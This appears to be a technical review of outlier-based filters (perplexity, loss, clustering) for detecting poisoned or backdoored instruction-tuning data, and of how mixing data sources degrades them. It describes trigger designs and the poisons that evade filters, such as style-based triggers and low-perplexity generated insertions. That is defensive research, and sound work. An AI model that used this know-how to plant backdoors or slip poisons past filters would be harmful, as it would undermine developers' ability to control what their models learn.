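# Outlier-based detection of poisoned instruction data in single-source and mixed datasets

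## Poisoned instruction data and how outlier filters work

In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts or alters a few training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer does not want. Outlier-based detection defends against this by scoring how unusual each training example is, and the developer deletes the highest-scoring examples before training. For language models, the usual setting is instruction tuning, which further trains a model that continues text on pairs of instructions and desired responses so that it answers requests. Researchers have tested most of these filters on data from one source or for one kind of task, but developers now tend to train on mixtures of code, mathematics, chat and safety examples from many sources. A filter that works on uniform data may not work on such a mixture.

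### Instruction examples and their poisons

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats each training example as a pair made up of an instruction, p, and a response, r. The researchers poisoned examples by keeping p and replacing r. In one experiment, the new responses still answered the question but also mentioned McDonald's.

Many poisons install a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature called the trigger. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used the phrase "James Bond" as a trigger. They trained models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples from each, and spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the datasets. On thirteen tasks absent from the training data, the models then labelled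 nearly all negative texts positive if they mentioned James Bond. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish triggers that are fixed strings, such as "cf", from those that are properties of the text, such as its syntax or style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also list topics, long templates and cues that cross languages as triggers. The McDonald's poison has no trigger because the attacker wants the name to appear in answers generally.

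A filter's success depends a good deal on whether the response reveals the poison. A dirty-label poison has a response that is visibly wrong for its instruction, such as Wan and colleagues' example of the sentence "I hate Joe Biden" labelled "positive". A clean-label poison has a response that looks correct. One of their examples is a lukewarm review that describes the characters as a bit bland but credits James Bond with saving the film. It is also labelled "positive", and a human annotator would probably choose the same label.

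Both terms come from classification, where a label is either right or wrong. Open-ended questions have no single right answer, so *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* counts a poison as clean-label if the response is meaningful, grammatical and follows the instruction. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers treat clean-label status as all-or-nothing, and propose measuring how much human labellers would disagree with the attacker's labels. A graded measure seems to suit generated text better, because a response can be slightly off without being wrong.

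### How poison gets in

According to Li and colleagues, researchers studying attacks at this stage most often assume that attackers inject malicious samples into the training data. Developers make this possible in several ordinary ways.

Crowdsourcing is one way poisoned examples can enter instruction data. Wan and colleagues point to Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks that anyone may contribute to, and to OpenAI's use of prompts that customers typed into its online interface. Some annotation projects let volunteers sign up anonymously.

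Developers also download data from sites such as Hugging Face, a model- and dataset-sharing site that hosts over 100,000 public datasets by Fendley and colleagues' count. A single download may contain several older collections. For example, one ingredient of the training mixture in *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, combines NuminaMath-1.5, OpenThoughts3, Mixture-of-Thoughts and AceReason. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had to trace the origin of such subsets by hand, to verify licences, not to look for tampering. Companies download data too. Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models and data, reports that the company Domyn tuned its own small model on about 260,000 response pairs from Ai2's Dolci collection.

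Instruction data can introduce unwanted behaviour without an attacker. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) dropped 4,306 rows about the assistant's identity from a public voice-assistant corpus because those rows would have interfered with how their own model describes itself.

Poisoned data can also enter through vendors. NVIDIA's team says in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it worked with data vendors to curate difficult research tasks that each need 50 to 100 web searches. A buyer may see little of how the vendor's staff or software produced the data.

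These cases show that outsiders have access, not that anyone has abused it. Wan and colleagues assume an attacker with similar access, who can place some 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and cannot see the model's weights during training.

### One source and many

Examples in a single-source dataset tend to be similar in length, tone and layout, as if one author had written them. Alpaca is a well-known dataset of this kind. context-awesome's *awesome-instruction-dataset*, a catalogue of open data, lists it as 52,000 English examples tagged "SI", for self-instruct, a method in which a language model generates new instructions and responses from a small set of samples. The training library Oumi puts one of two fixed preambles before each Alpaca instruction, depending on whether the example includes extra input. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* used a dataset of the same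 size in which GPT-4 wrote every response.

Lambert and colleagues assembled the Tülu 3 mixture, which has 939,344 prompts from 19 sources, to tune an open model. Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant conversations, expert workers wrote No Robots, and WildChat contains real users' exchanges with a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote many of the mathematics solutions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs.

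*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a more recent mixture, Dolci Instruct SFT, with 2,152,112 prompts from 22 sources. The two mixtures compare as follows when grouped by domain.

| Domain | Tülu 3 | Dolci Instruct SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 146,852 (16%) | 446,440 (21%) |
| Mathematics | 334,252 (36%) | 269,937 (13%) |
| Code | 142,275 (15%) | 328,614 (15%) |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 (12%) | 110,295 (5%) |
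| Multilingual | 100,000 (11%) | 99,987 (5%) |
| Knowledge, science and classical language tasks | 104,982 (11%) | 198,806 (9%) |
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning | none | 470,454 (22%) |
| Tool use | none | 227,579 (11%) |

The number of safety examples hardly changed between the two mixtures, but their share fell by more than half because the rest of the mixture grew. A third of the newer mixture comes from domains that the older one lacked. Its tool-use examples contain function specifications, calls written as Python code and the output of other programs, and look very little like conversation.

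Other recent recipes also differ, so there is no standard mixture on which to calibrate a filter. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has about 3.5 million competitive-programming examples and about 135,000 safety examples. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture in which about 75% of the tokens come from agentic coding, where a model works through a software task in many steps. Xu and colleagues release a mixture that also includes images and audio. Alpaca itself now makes up 16% of a 10,000-record research mixture in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), alongside jailbreak prompts and school mathematics.

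*Puro-2B* (2026) balances a Tülu 3 subset by response tokens, with 45% for general data, 25% for mathematics and 10% each for code, instruction following and safety. But a filter deletes whole examples, so its errors are easier to follow when counted by example rather than by token.

### Score, threshold, deletion, training

The filters differ in what they measure but share one procedure:

1. Compute an outlier score s(p, r) for every example. It may be the perplexity of the text (how improbable the text is under a language model), the model's loss on the response, the example's distance from others in the model's hidden representations, or a property of the gradient that the example produces in training.
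2. Choose a threshold t. This can be a fixed value of the score or a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5%. A pooled threshold applies one cut-off to the whole mixture, and a within-source threshold sets a separate cut-off for each source.
3. Delete every example with s(p, r) > t.
4. Train on the remainder.

Developers already use this procedure for quality control. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA translated safety examples into six languages, translated them back into English and measured how similar the result was to the original. It deleted every example with a similarity below 0.8, which removed roughly 10–15% in each language. It also spot-checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand.

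That score measures something close to the fault the team wanted to remove, which was bad translation. An outlier score measures how unusual an example is, and the filter uses this as a sign of poisoning, so its quality depends on how closely the unusual examples in the dataset match the poisoned ones.

### Measuring a filter

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 examples, of which 100 are poisoned, and that a filter flags 575 of them.

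| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (80 of 575, or 14%).

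Precision is low here, even though the other two figures look good, because clean examples outnumber poisons 99 to 1. The imbalance gets worse when the dataset grows and the number of poisons doesn't. If the same 100 poisons were in a mixture as large as Tülu 3, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the filter would flag about 47,000 clean examples, too many to review by hand at reasonable cost, and fewer than one in 500 flagged examples would be poisoned.

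All three figures depend on the chosen threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead measures the score itself, as the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that poisoned examples tend to look more ordinary than clean ones. The table gives only a range for the AUROC. Leaving ties aside, each flagged poisoned example outranks each kept clean example, so the AUROC is at least 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Each kept poisoned example ranks below each flagged clean example, which lowers the maximum by 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, to 0.99. This range is wide, and a paper that reports only one threshold doesn't give readers enough information to narrow it.

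Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average over triggered test inputs, each scored 1 if the trained model shows the attacker's behaviour, 0 if it does not, and somewhere in between for uncertain or partial cases. Measuring it requires a training run, so counting deleted examples can't replace it. The filter in the table leaves 20 poisoned examples behind, and whether those are enough for the attack to work depends on the poison, the model and the rest of the data. Wan and colleagues found that the defences they tried, including data filtering, gave only moderate protection and lowered test accuracy.

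In a mixed dataset, a single false-positive rate can hide which sources lose clean examples. One source in Tülu 3 has 29,980 examples that teach precise instruction following, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A filter could delete all of them and nothing else, and its false-positive rate would be 3.2%, below the 5% in the table.

A clean-only test runs the filter on data with no poison, so every example it removes is an error and such losses are easy to see. If the filter always deletes the top 5% of examples, its false-positive rate on clean data is 5% by construction, and the test is useful only for showing which sources the deleted examples came from.

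### The assumption behind the filters

Every outlier filter assumes that clean examples resemble each other, so their scores fall in a narrow band, and that poisoned examples are few and score outside that band. The poisoned examples must be few because the filter usually derives its norm from the data themselves, and a large enough group of poisoned examples would shift that norm towards itself.

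One process wrote the examples in a dataset like Alpaca, so a response that breaks the pattern is somewhat suspicious. For example, the second attack in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* teaches a model to refuse harmless requests. In a dataset made up almost entirely of helpful answers, a cluster of refusals is unusual enough to inspect. Refusals are less unusual in Tülu 3, which contains about 111,000 safety and non-compliance examples, because the developer wants the model to refuse many of those requests.

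Such examples can become legitimate outliers, meaning clean, useful examples that receive high outlier scores. Small groups are the most likely to be affected. For example, Lambert and colleagues repeat 24 hardcoded prompts so that they make up 240 of 939,344 examples. Many poisons are also tiny, repetitive groups that train a prescribed answer, so a filter cannot distinguish the two by counts alone.

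Outlier filters assume that clean examples lie close together and that poisoned examples lie apart from them. Research on poisoning has mostly targeted the second assumption, by designing poisons that do not lie apart. The first can fail without any effort from an attacker, when a developer combines code, proofs, small talk and refusals in one training set. Which examples does each filter then delete, and does it still find the poison?

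## What mixing sources does to an outlier score

Combining sources can change which examples a filter deletes, even when the poison, the score and the clean examples stay the same, because the threshold changes. A developer who sets the threshold on chat data alone will choose a different value from one who sets it on chat and code together.

### One threshold for several sources

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, describe varied data with a mixture model that they take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. In a training set with k sources, source i supplies a share γᵢ of the clean examples, and those examples follow a distribution Dᵢ of their own. The clean data as a whole follow the weighted sum

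D = γ₁D₁ + γ₂D₂ + … + γₖDₖ,

where the shares add up to 1.

The same sum gives the false-positive rate. Write Tᵢ(t) for the share of clean examples in source i that score above a threshold t. A pooled threshold then has the false-positive rate

FPR(t) = γ₁T₁(t) + γ₂T₂(t) + … + γₖTₖ(t).

A developer who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% chooses the threshold t at which this sum equals 0.05. Suppose one source, h, scores well above the rest. As t rises, the other terms become negligible while the term for h is still large, so the condition becomes roughly γₕTₕ(t) = 0.05. The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring source, and modest changes in the other sources' scores hardly move it.

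Nearly all the deleted examples also come from that source. Its false-positive rate is about 0.05/γₕ, where γₕ is its share of the data, so the rate is 10% if the source makes up half of the data and 25% if it makes up a fifth. If its share is below 5%, the filter can delete the whole source and then start on the next one. The upper tail of a source's scores matters more here than the average, so a source with an ordinary average but a wide spread can have the same effect.

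The model assumes each example belongs to exactly one group. Real sources overlap somewhat, since people also ask chatbots for code, but the argument holds as long as the sources' scores differ.

### An invented mixture

Consider 100,000 clean examples from four sources. Scores in each source follow a normal distribution N(m, s) with mean m and standard deviation s. The last two columns show what a pooled threshold deletes at an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

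| Source | Clean examples | Scores | Deleted | Share of source deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 50,000 | N(2.0, 0.4) | 20 | 0.04% |
| Mathematics | 25,000 | N(1.5, 0.3) | 0 | 0% |
| Code | 20,000 | N(3.0, 0.5) | 4,969 | 25% |
| Safety | 5,000 | N(2.2, 0.4) | 11 | 0.2% |

An attacker adds 100 poisoned chat examples with scores N(3.2, 0.4), so a typical poison scores three standard deviations above the average clean chat example. On chat alone, a false-positive rate of 5% gives a threshold of 2.66 and a recall of 91%. On the full mixture, the same rate gives a threshold of 3.34, and recall falls to 36%. The approximation above predicts this threshold well. Code makes up a fifth of the data, so a 5% false-positive rate overall should remove a quarter of the code examples, and a quarter of the code scores lie above 3.34.

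The developer can restore the lost recall by lowering the threshold back to 2.66, but the filter would then delete about 18% of all clean examples, including three quarters of the code.

AUROC barely reflects this, falling only from 0.98 on chat alone to 0.91 on the mixture, because a randomly chosen poisoned example outranks nearly all clean examples from chat, mathematics and safety. But the deletions come from the very top of the ranking, where most examples are code.

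The attacker's choice of source also matters. Suppose the 100 poisons are in mathematics instead, again three standard deviations above the average of their source, with scores N(2.4, 0.3). A filter run on mathematics alone would still find 91% of them, but the pooled threshold would find about 0.1%, so probably none. If the poisons are in code, with scores N(4.5, 0.5), the pooled threshold would find 99% of them. Mixing therefore makes poisons harder to find in low-scoring sources and easier to find in the highest-scoring one. A separate threshold for each source would remove this difference, provided the developer knows which source each example came from.

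### A clean-only test on images and captions

The closest measurement of this effect comes from image-text data. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a poison filter of the same name and ran it on clean data, both from single sources and from a mixture.

TraceGuard converts every image and every text into vectors with fixed, pretrained encoders, then computes six features for each image-text pair. Most of these compare the pair's neighbours among the images with its neighbours among the texts, and one measures how often a phrase recurs in the dataset. The filter ranks all pairs on each feature, combines the results into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%. It then looks for a set of pairs with much higher counts than the rest and deletes it. The filter also sets the size of this set, using a rule that favours larger sets as long as the difference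 in counts stays large.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard deleted on average 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The clean-only test used four sets of data: CC3M, which pairs web images with text from their pages; the training and validation parts of COCO, whose captions paid annotators wrote; and CIRR, whose texts describe how one image differs from another. The mixture contained equal numbers of examples from each set.

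| Source | Deleted when filtered alone | Deleted within the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.00% | 41.42% |
| COCO training | 10.00% | 7.07% |
| COCO validation | 5.01% | 5.73% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.77% |
| All four | not applicable | 20.00% |

In the mixture, CC3M lost about eight times as many examples as it did alone, while the COCO training data lost slightly fewer than it did alone. The mixture model predicts this pattern when one source ranks above the others.

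Nobody ran the filter on CIRR alone, so part of the rise to 20% might come from CIRR being difficult data in any setting. That cannot explain the whole rise, because the average loss across the other three sources also rises, from 6.7% to 18.1%.

The contrast between sources is more informative than the exact percentages. TraceGuard picks its initial deletion rate from a fixed list and uses the smallest value if no set stands out. The 5% results for single sources probably reflect that minimum and may not mean the filter found 5% of the examples suspicious.

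The increase probably occurs because TraceGuard ranks examples across the whole dataset. Web text often fits its image loosely, so CC3M pairs would tend to rank above COCO pairs on several features at once, and the filter uses this kind of agreement as its sign of poisoning. Li, Xiao and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they find that agreement between features does not prevent errors. On CC3M alone, the filter deleted 43% of the clean examples that ranked in the top tenth on three or more features. In the mixture, it deleted 15% of the clean examples that ranked in the top tenth on none.

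Other image filters also make more errors when their clean data are varied or their model of normal data is incomplete. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a clustering filter on two datasets with no poisoned images. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, the filter flagged nothing in five training runs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, it flagged 3.46% and 3.00% of the images in two runs and none in the other three. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the datasets differ in more than variety, so this is weak evidence that variety caused the errors.

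*SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that compares training images with a small set of verified clean examples. The filter wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when those examples covered all classes equally, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the researchers sampled them without regard to class. The examples a filter uses to define normal data apparently need to include each kind of clean data.

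### How far this carries over to text

The TraceGuard result probably holds in the same direction for instruction data, because ranking examples from different sources on one scale does not depend on images. The size of the effect may differ, since five of the six features need both an image and a text. A developer could try comparing instructions with responses in the same way, but Li, Xiao and colleagues did not test this. Their error rates also depend on the encoder. On one poisoned dataset, the filter deleted 7% of the clean examples with one encoder and 50% with another.

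Research on selecting training data gives more direct evidence about text, although it aims to improve data quality and does not involve poison. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on part of a pretraining corpus and used it to compute the perplexity of the remaining texts. They did this for the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 domains, and only about 16% of it comes from general web pages. Dolma has seven domains, and about 81% of it comes from one web crawl. Log perplexity had a single symmetric peak on Dolma and several peaks on the Pile, as one would expect from a sum of different distributions.

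The researchers then kept the half of the Pile with the highest perplexity. The shares of two web collections nearly doubled, while the shares of code from GitHub, physics and mathematics papers from ArXiv and medical papers from PubMed Central fell to a third or less of their original size. Code therefore tended to score low, the reverse of the invented example. Deleting the highest-perplexity texts from this corpus would probably remove mostly web pages. A developer cannot assume that the same source, whether code or another, will always lose the most text.

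Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did similar work on instruction data in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They collected the full versions of the datasets behind Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3 (5.8 million examples in total), and selected the examples with the highest scores on two measures. One was an untuned model's loss on the example. The other, IFD, is the model's loss on the response given the instruction, divided by its loss on the response alone.

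High-loss examples tended to come from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, and high-IFD examples from ShareGPT, a set of conversations between users and ChatGPT. The paper's main text reverses the two, but its chart caption and benchmark results support this reading. Models trained on the high-IFD examples scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and 17.0 on SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage. Models trained on the high-loss examples scored 5.6 and 80.3. Although both scores are computed from a model's loss, an outlier filter with a single threshold for the pooled data would delete mostly FLAN examples if it used loss and mostly ShareGPT examples if it used IFD.

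Ivison and colleagues also found that scores were on different scales. They measured how similar each example was to sample questions from seven benchmarks, and the similarities for school mathematics were consistently higher than those for chat. When they averaged the scores across benchmarks, mathematics dominated the selection. Taking the best remaining example for each benchmark in turn instead raised the average result from 47.9 to 50.9.

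### Legitimate outliers

In a mixture, an example may score high only because of the group it belongs to. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a poisoning defence may treat harmless differences between subgroups as an attack. They recommend checking false positives within each harmless subgroup, because a filter can exclude a disproportionate share of an unusual subgroup. They also note the opposite risk, that an attacker may target a natural subgroup and leave overall performance almost unchanged.

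Different measures give high scores to different legitimate examples. Texts in rare languages score high mainly on perplexity and loss, because a model that has seen little of a language predicts its words poorly. These texts can also form small groups far from everything else in the model's hidden representations, so filters that use clustering or distance can give them high scores too. The multilingual examples in Tülu 3 cover dozens of languages, so some of those groups must be small.

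The perplexity of code is harder to predict. It was low on the Pile, where the scoring model had seen plenty of code in training, but it could well be high under a model trained mainly on conversation. Code poses a more predictable problem for clustering, because it differs from prose in vocabulary and layout whichever model computes the representations.

Whether a long proof looks like an outlier depends on how the score handles length. *Brevity is the soul of wit* (2024), a study of code files, found that average perplexity per token fell as files grew longer, up to the model's context limit of 4,096 tokens. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more context. If proofs behave the same way, a long one will look ordinary when the score averages the loss per token but extreme when it sums the loss over all tokens. Gradient scores involve the same choice between summing and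 averaging.

The model has little context for predicting the tokens in a short refusal, and the average loss over so few tokens is noisy. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are independent. The average loss then has a standard deviation of 0.5 for a 16-token refusal and 0.05 for a 1,600-token proof. Real tokens are not independent, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but short responses should still appear more often at both ends of the ranking.

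Refusals are also repetitive. Bi and colleagues describe clustering defences as searching for small clusters tied to one label, and a few hundred near-identical refusals could look much like such a cluster. A feature such as TraceGuard's phrase frequency would also pick up their stock wording.

Formatting alone can make a clean example an outlier. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) reports that one text had a perplexity of 13 under Google's Gemma model when it was plain and 417 when it was in the model's own chat format. Over 48 texts, the format raised perplexity from 12.2 to 170.8, although the same model performed well on coding tasks. If only some sources in a mixture use such markup, a perplexity filter may sort examples by format.

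### What deleting them costs

Losing 5% of a large training set does not necessarily hurt performance much. Ivison and colleagues picked 326,000 examples, about 6% of their pool, by how closely the model's hidden representations of them matched those of sample benchmark questions. Training on this selection gave an average score of 50.9, compared with 50.8 for the whole pool. The effect of deleting examples depends on whether the remaining data still cover what the model would have learned from them.

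Rarity tends to raise an example's outlier score and also makes the example harder to replace. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, Feldman showed in theory that a model must memorise rare subgroups to make as few errors as possible on new data, because many subgroups appear in the training set only once. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found this in real datasets by matching individual training examples with closely related test examples that depended on them.

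Feldman's theory concerns classification, where each example has one correct label. An instruction-tuned model has already learned from pretraining, so it may not need its only training example of, say, a refusal in Welsh. It might combine what it learned from English refusals with the Welsh it learned in pretraining. The theory gives a reason to expect harm from deleting rare examples, but no estimate of how much.

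Experiments that withhold whole sources give some idea of how much performance could fall if a filter removed useful data. The *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving out each of seven groups of instruction data in turn during the second stage of tuning. Performance fell most without the Tülu 3 data or without a science collection from NVIDIA's Nemotron data, and the developers adjusted their mixture accordingly. A filter would seldom remove an entire group, so these drops are closer to an upper limit on the loss from filtering.

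Ivison and colleagues measured a less complete loss. From the full versions of the Tülu 3 datasets, they selected 939,000 examples that most resembled a set of difficult chat questions. A model trained on these examples scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 75.6 for a model trained on a random selection. But it scored only 49.4 on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, against 71.1 for the other model, and its average over seven benchmarks was also lower, at 67.3 against 74.6. The two training sets were the same size, so the loss came from what the selection left out.

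Pretraining shows a similar pattern. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced the corpus of that name, compares models each trained on the same amount of text from one of six corpora. Models trained on single-source corpora fitted a diverse set of domains poorly, and those trained on multi-source corpora did better.

An overall average can hide such losses. When Ankner and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the high-perplexity half of the Pile, its average score rose from 18.63 to 20.67, but its score on symbolic problem solving fell from 4.88 to 2.91. The half they removed contained most of the code and scientific papers, which may explain the drop, though the researchers left that question to future work.

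Removing unusual examples can also help. *When Less is More* (2023) reports that a model trained on the middle half of a web corpus, ranked by perplexity, had about 1% lower perplexity than one trained on the full corpus. Ivison and colleagues similarly kept 326,000 examples from the middle of their instruction pool, ranked by loss, but the average score was 41.3, compared with 44.5 for a random selection. These results are consistent with the view that the extremes of a web corpus contain a lot of junk, while the extremes of a mixture contain whole kinds of task. The comparison is loose because the second experiment kept a much smaller fraction of the data and measured performance differently.

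Deleting clean examples may even make the remaining poison more effective. Gupta and colleagues analyse an idealised classifier that gives every member of a subgroup the most common label in that subgroup. An attacker needs more poisoned examples than clean ones in a subgroup to control the classifier's answers there. In a subgroup with 60 clean examples, 40 poisoned ones are too few, but they are enough if a filter deletes 25 of the clean examples and misses the poisoned ones.

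Li, Xiao and colleagues saw a possible case of this with an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. TraceGuard found 91% of the attack's poisons, yet in a controlled comparison the attack success rate rose from 81% without filtering to 92% with it. The rate was 79% when they deleted only the poisons TraceGuard had found, and 94% when they instead deleted the same number of examples as TraceGuard, chosen at random from the clean data. Random deletion of clean examples produced no comparable rise for the three other attacks in the comparison. Each figure comes from a single training run.

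## Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter deletes the examples that a language model predicts worst. For a text x of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/30 would have a perplexity of 30. The developer can use a ready-made scoring model, often GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, so the filter can run before any training starts.

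A perplexity filter can score the instruction, the response given the instruction, or the two together. If an attacker changes only the responses to ordinary instructions, as in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, a filter that scores only the instructions can do no better than chance.

### Whole examples and single words

The simplest filter computes one perplexity for each example. This works best on short texts, because a single strange word affects the average less in a long text. Suppose an attacker inserts one token with a probability of one in a million into a text with a perplexity of 30. Ignoring the effect on later tokens, the perplexity rises to about 49 if the text has 20 tokens, but only to about 31 if it has 400.

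*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for individual words that seem out of place. The test deletes each word in turn and gives that word a suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. In the sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" greatly lowers the perplexity, so "cf" gets a high score. A text of n words needs n + 1 perplexity calculations, which takes little compute for a film review but a lot for a long mathematical solution.

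Qi and colleagues designed ONION mainly to clean the inputs of a model that might already have a backdoor, so it removes suspicious words and keeps the rest of the text. A developer can turn it into a data filter by deleting every example that contains a word that scores above the threshold.

ONION's published counts give an idea of how well it would work for deleting whole examples. On a test set of film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, ONION removed at least one word from 709 of 912 poisoned reviews (78%) and from 524 of 1,821 clean ones (29%). Deleting all of these reviews would give good recall but an unacceptable false-positive rate. The threshold suited its original purpose because removing individual words lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Deleting whole examples requires a much stricter threshold. Most of the clean words that ONION removed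 were rare, so the legitimate outliers here are texts with unusual vocabulary.

### Poisons that raise perplexity

Rare-token triggers raise perplexity because they hardly ever appear in such a context in the scoring model's training data. Common words can also raise it if the attacker inserts them at random positions. When Qi and colleagues used ONION to clean training data for a film-review classifier, the attack success rate fell by 77 to 87 percentage points for single-word triggers, whether rare or common. For a whole-sentence trigger, it fell by only 3 points. ONION removed some words of the sentence, and the classifier learned the remaining ones as a trigger.

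Deleting the whole example would avoid that failure, but the filter only flags examples with high perplexity. *RAP* (2021), which compares ONION with another defence, explains that a natural trigger sentence hardly changes the perplexity of the text around it.

Clumsy poisons can also be hard to separate from clean data, even in a uniform dataset. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, hid 50 poisoned examples in a film-review dataset of 6,970 sentences. Their method replaced words until the trigger phrase no longer appeared, which left broken English such as "J flows brilliant is great". They then ranked all sentences by GPT-2 perplexity. A reviewer who inspected the top 622, about 9% of the data, would have found 18 of the 50 poisons, averaged over three trigger phrases. Inspecting as many sentences at random would have found four or five,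 so the ranking helped, but the reviewer would still have had to read some 600 clean sentences. Clean sentences ranked high partly because critics write complicated sentences, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside , #9 never quite ignites".

The best evidence for perplexity filters comes from work on Hindi. In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured the perplexity of each whole training example, deleted those above the 95th percentile of a clean validation set, and retrained the classifier. They tested two attacks, one that inserted an uncommon Hindi word and one that appended a short, natural sentence. For a sentiment classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, filtering reduced the success rate of the inserted-word attack from 66.4% to 45.2% with GPT-2 as the scoring model, 40.0% with Gemma-2B and 41.5% with LLaMA-2.

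Averaged over three datasets and three classifiers, the results were as follows.

| Attack | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 53% | 31% | 23% | 31% |
| Appended sentence | 62% | 42% | 37% | 26% |

The filter reduced the attack success rate in every combination, including those with the natural sentence, which ONION had failed to remove from English reviews. The results also depended on the scoring model, and neither of the two larger models was best for both attacks.

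The reason the filter worked is less clear. Layek and colleagues do not report its recall, its false-positive rate or the classifiers' accuracy after filtering. They also kept only poisoned texts whose perplexity the trigger raised by 2.5 or less, and the average rise was about 0.6 for the inserted word and 1.2 for the sentence. Without the perplexities of the clean texts, it is unclear whether such small rises would push many poisoned texts past the 95th percentile. The poisoning rate was 10%, much higher than in most instruction-tuning attacks, and the listed settings include only one random seed. The results support using perplexity with a clean reference set, but only for one kind of text.

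### Poisons that leave perplexity alone

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ONION as a detector on three datasets: AG News (news articles sorted by topic), TREC (short questions sorted by type) and Alpaca. They set the threshold on clean data for a false-positive rate of about 5% (the actual rates were 5.3%, 5.8% and 4.4%). They tested two attacks, one that inserted two ordinary adverbs and one that rewrote the whole instruction in an emotional style.

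| Dataset | Inserted words: AUROC | Inserted words: recall | Emotional style: AUROC | Emotional style: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.94 | 51% | 0.57 | 6% |
| TREC | 0.92 | 52% | 0.49 | 6% |
| Alpaca | 0.56 | 10% | 0.65 | 4% |

Recall for the emotional style is about the same as the false-positive rate, so deleting the same number of examples at random would have caught about as many poisons. A style spreads over the whole sentence, so deleting any one word does not remove it. On Alpaca, these poisons tended to rank above clean examples (AUROC 0.65), but few reached the top 5%, which the filter deletes.

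The inserted words are more relevant to mixtures, because the same attack was much harder to detect on Alpaca. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop in detection. An adverb probably fits more naturally into a request than into a news report. Alpaca's instructions also cover many kinds of task, so more of its clean examples may contain a word that GPT-2 scores as unlikely. If task variety is the cause, it already makes detection harder within a single-source dataset, and a mixture would have more of it.

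*Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) also reports low recall for ONION, against triggers that preserve the sentence's syntax.

### Poisons that lower perplexity

Some poisoned examples are easier to predict than the clean data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 20 language tasks with 500 examples each and added 25 or 50 poisoned examples. The poisoned responses contained insertions such as an advertisement for an invented company. Their average perplexity was 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign responses in the training set. A filter that deletes high-perplexity responses would tend to keep the poisoned ones.

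Two features of the comparison probably widened the gap. Gemma2-27B both wrote the poisoned responses and scored them, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own writing. Also, the benign responses came from Super-NaturalInstructions and covered many tasks, while the poisoned ones were all fluent generated text. In a mixture like Tülu 3, where language models wrote many of the clean responses too, a perplexity of 7.8 might look ordinary. The paper reports averages but no recall at any threshold, so it does not establish how many poisoned examples a filter would miss.

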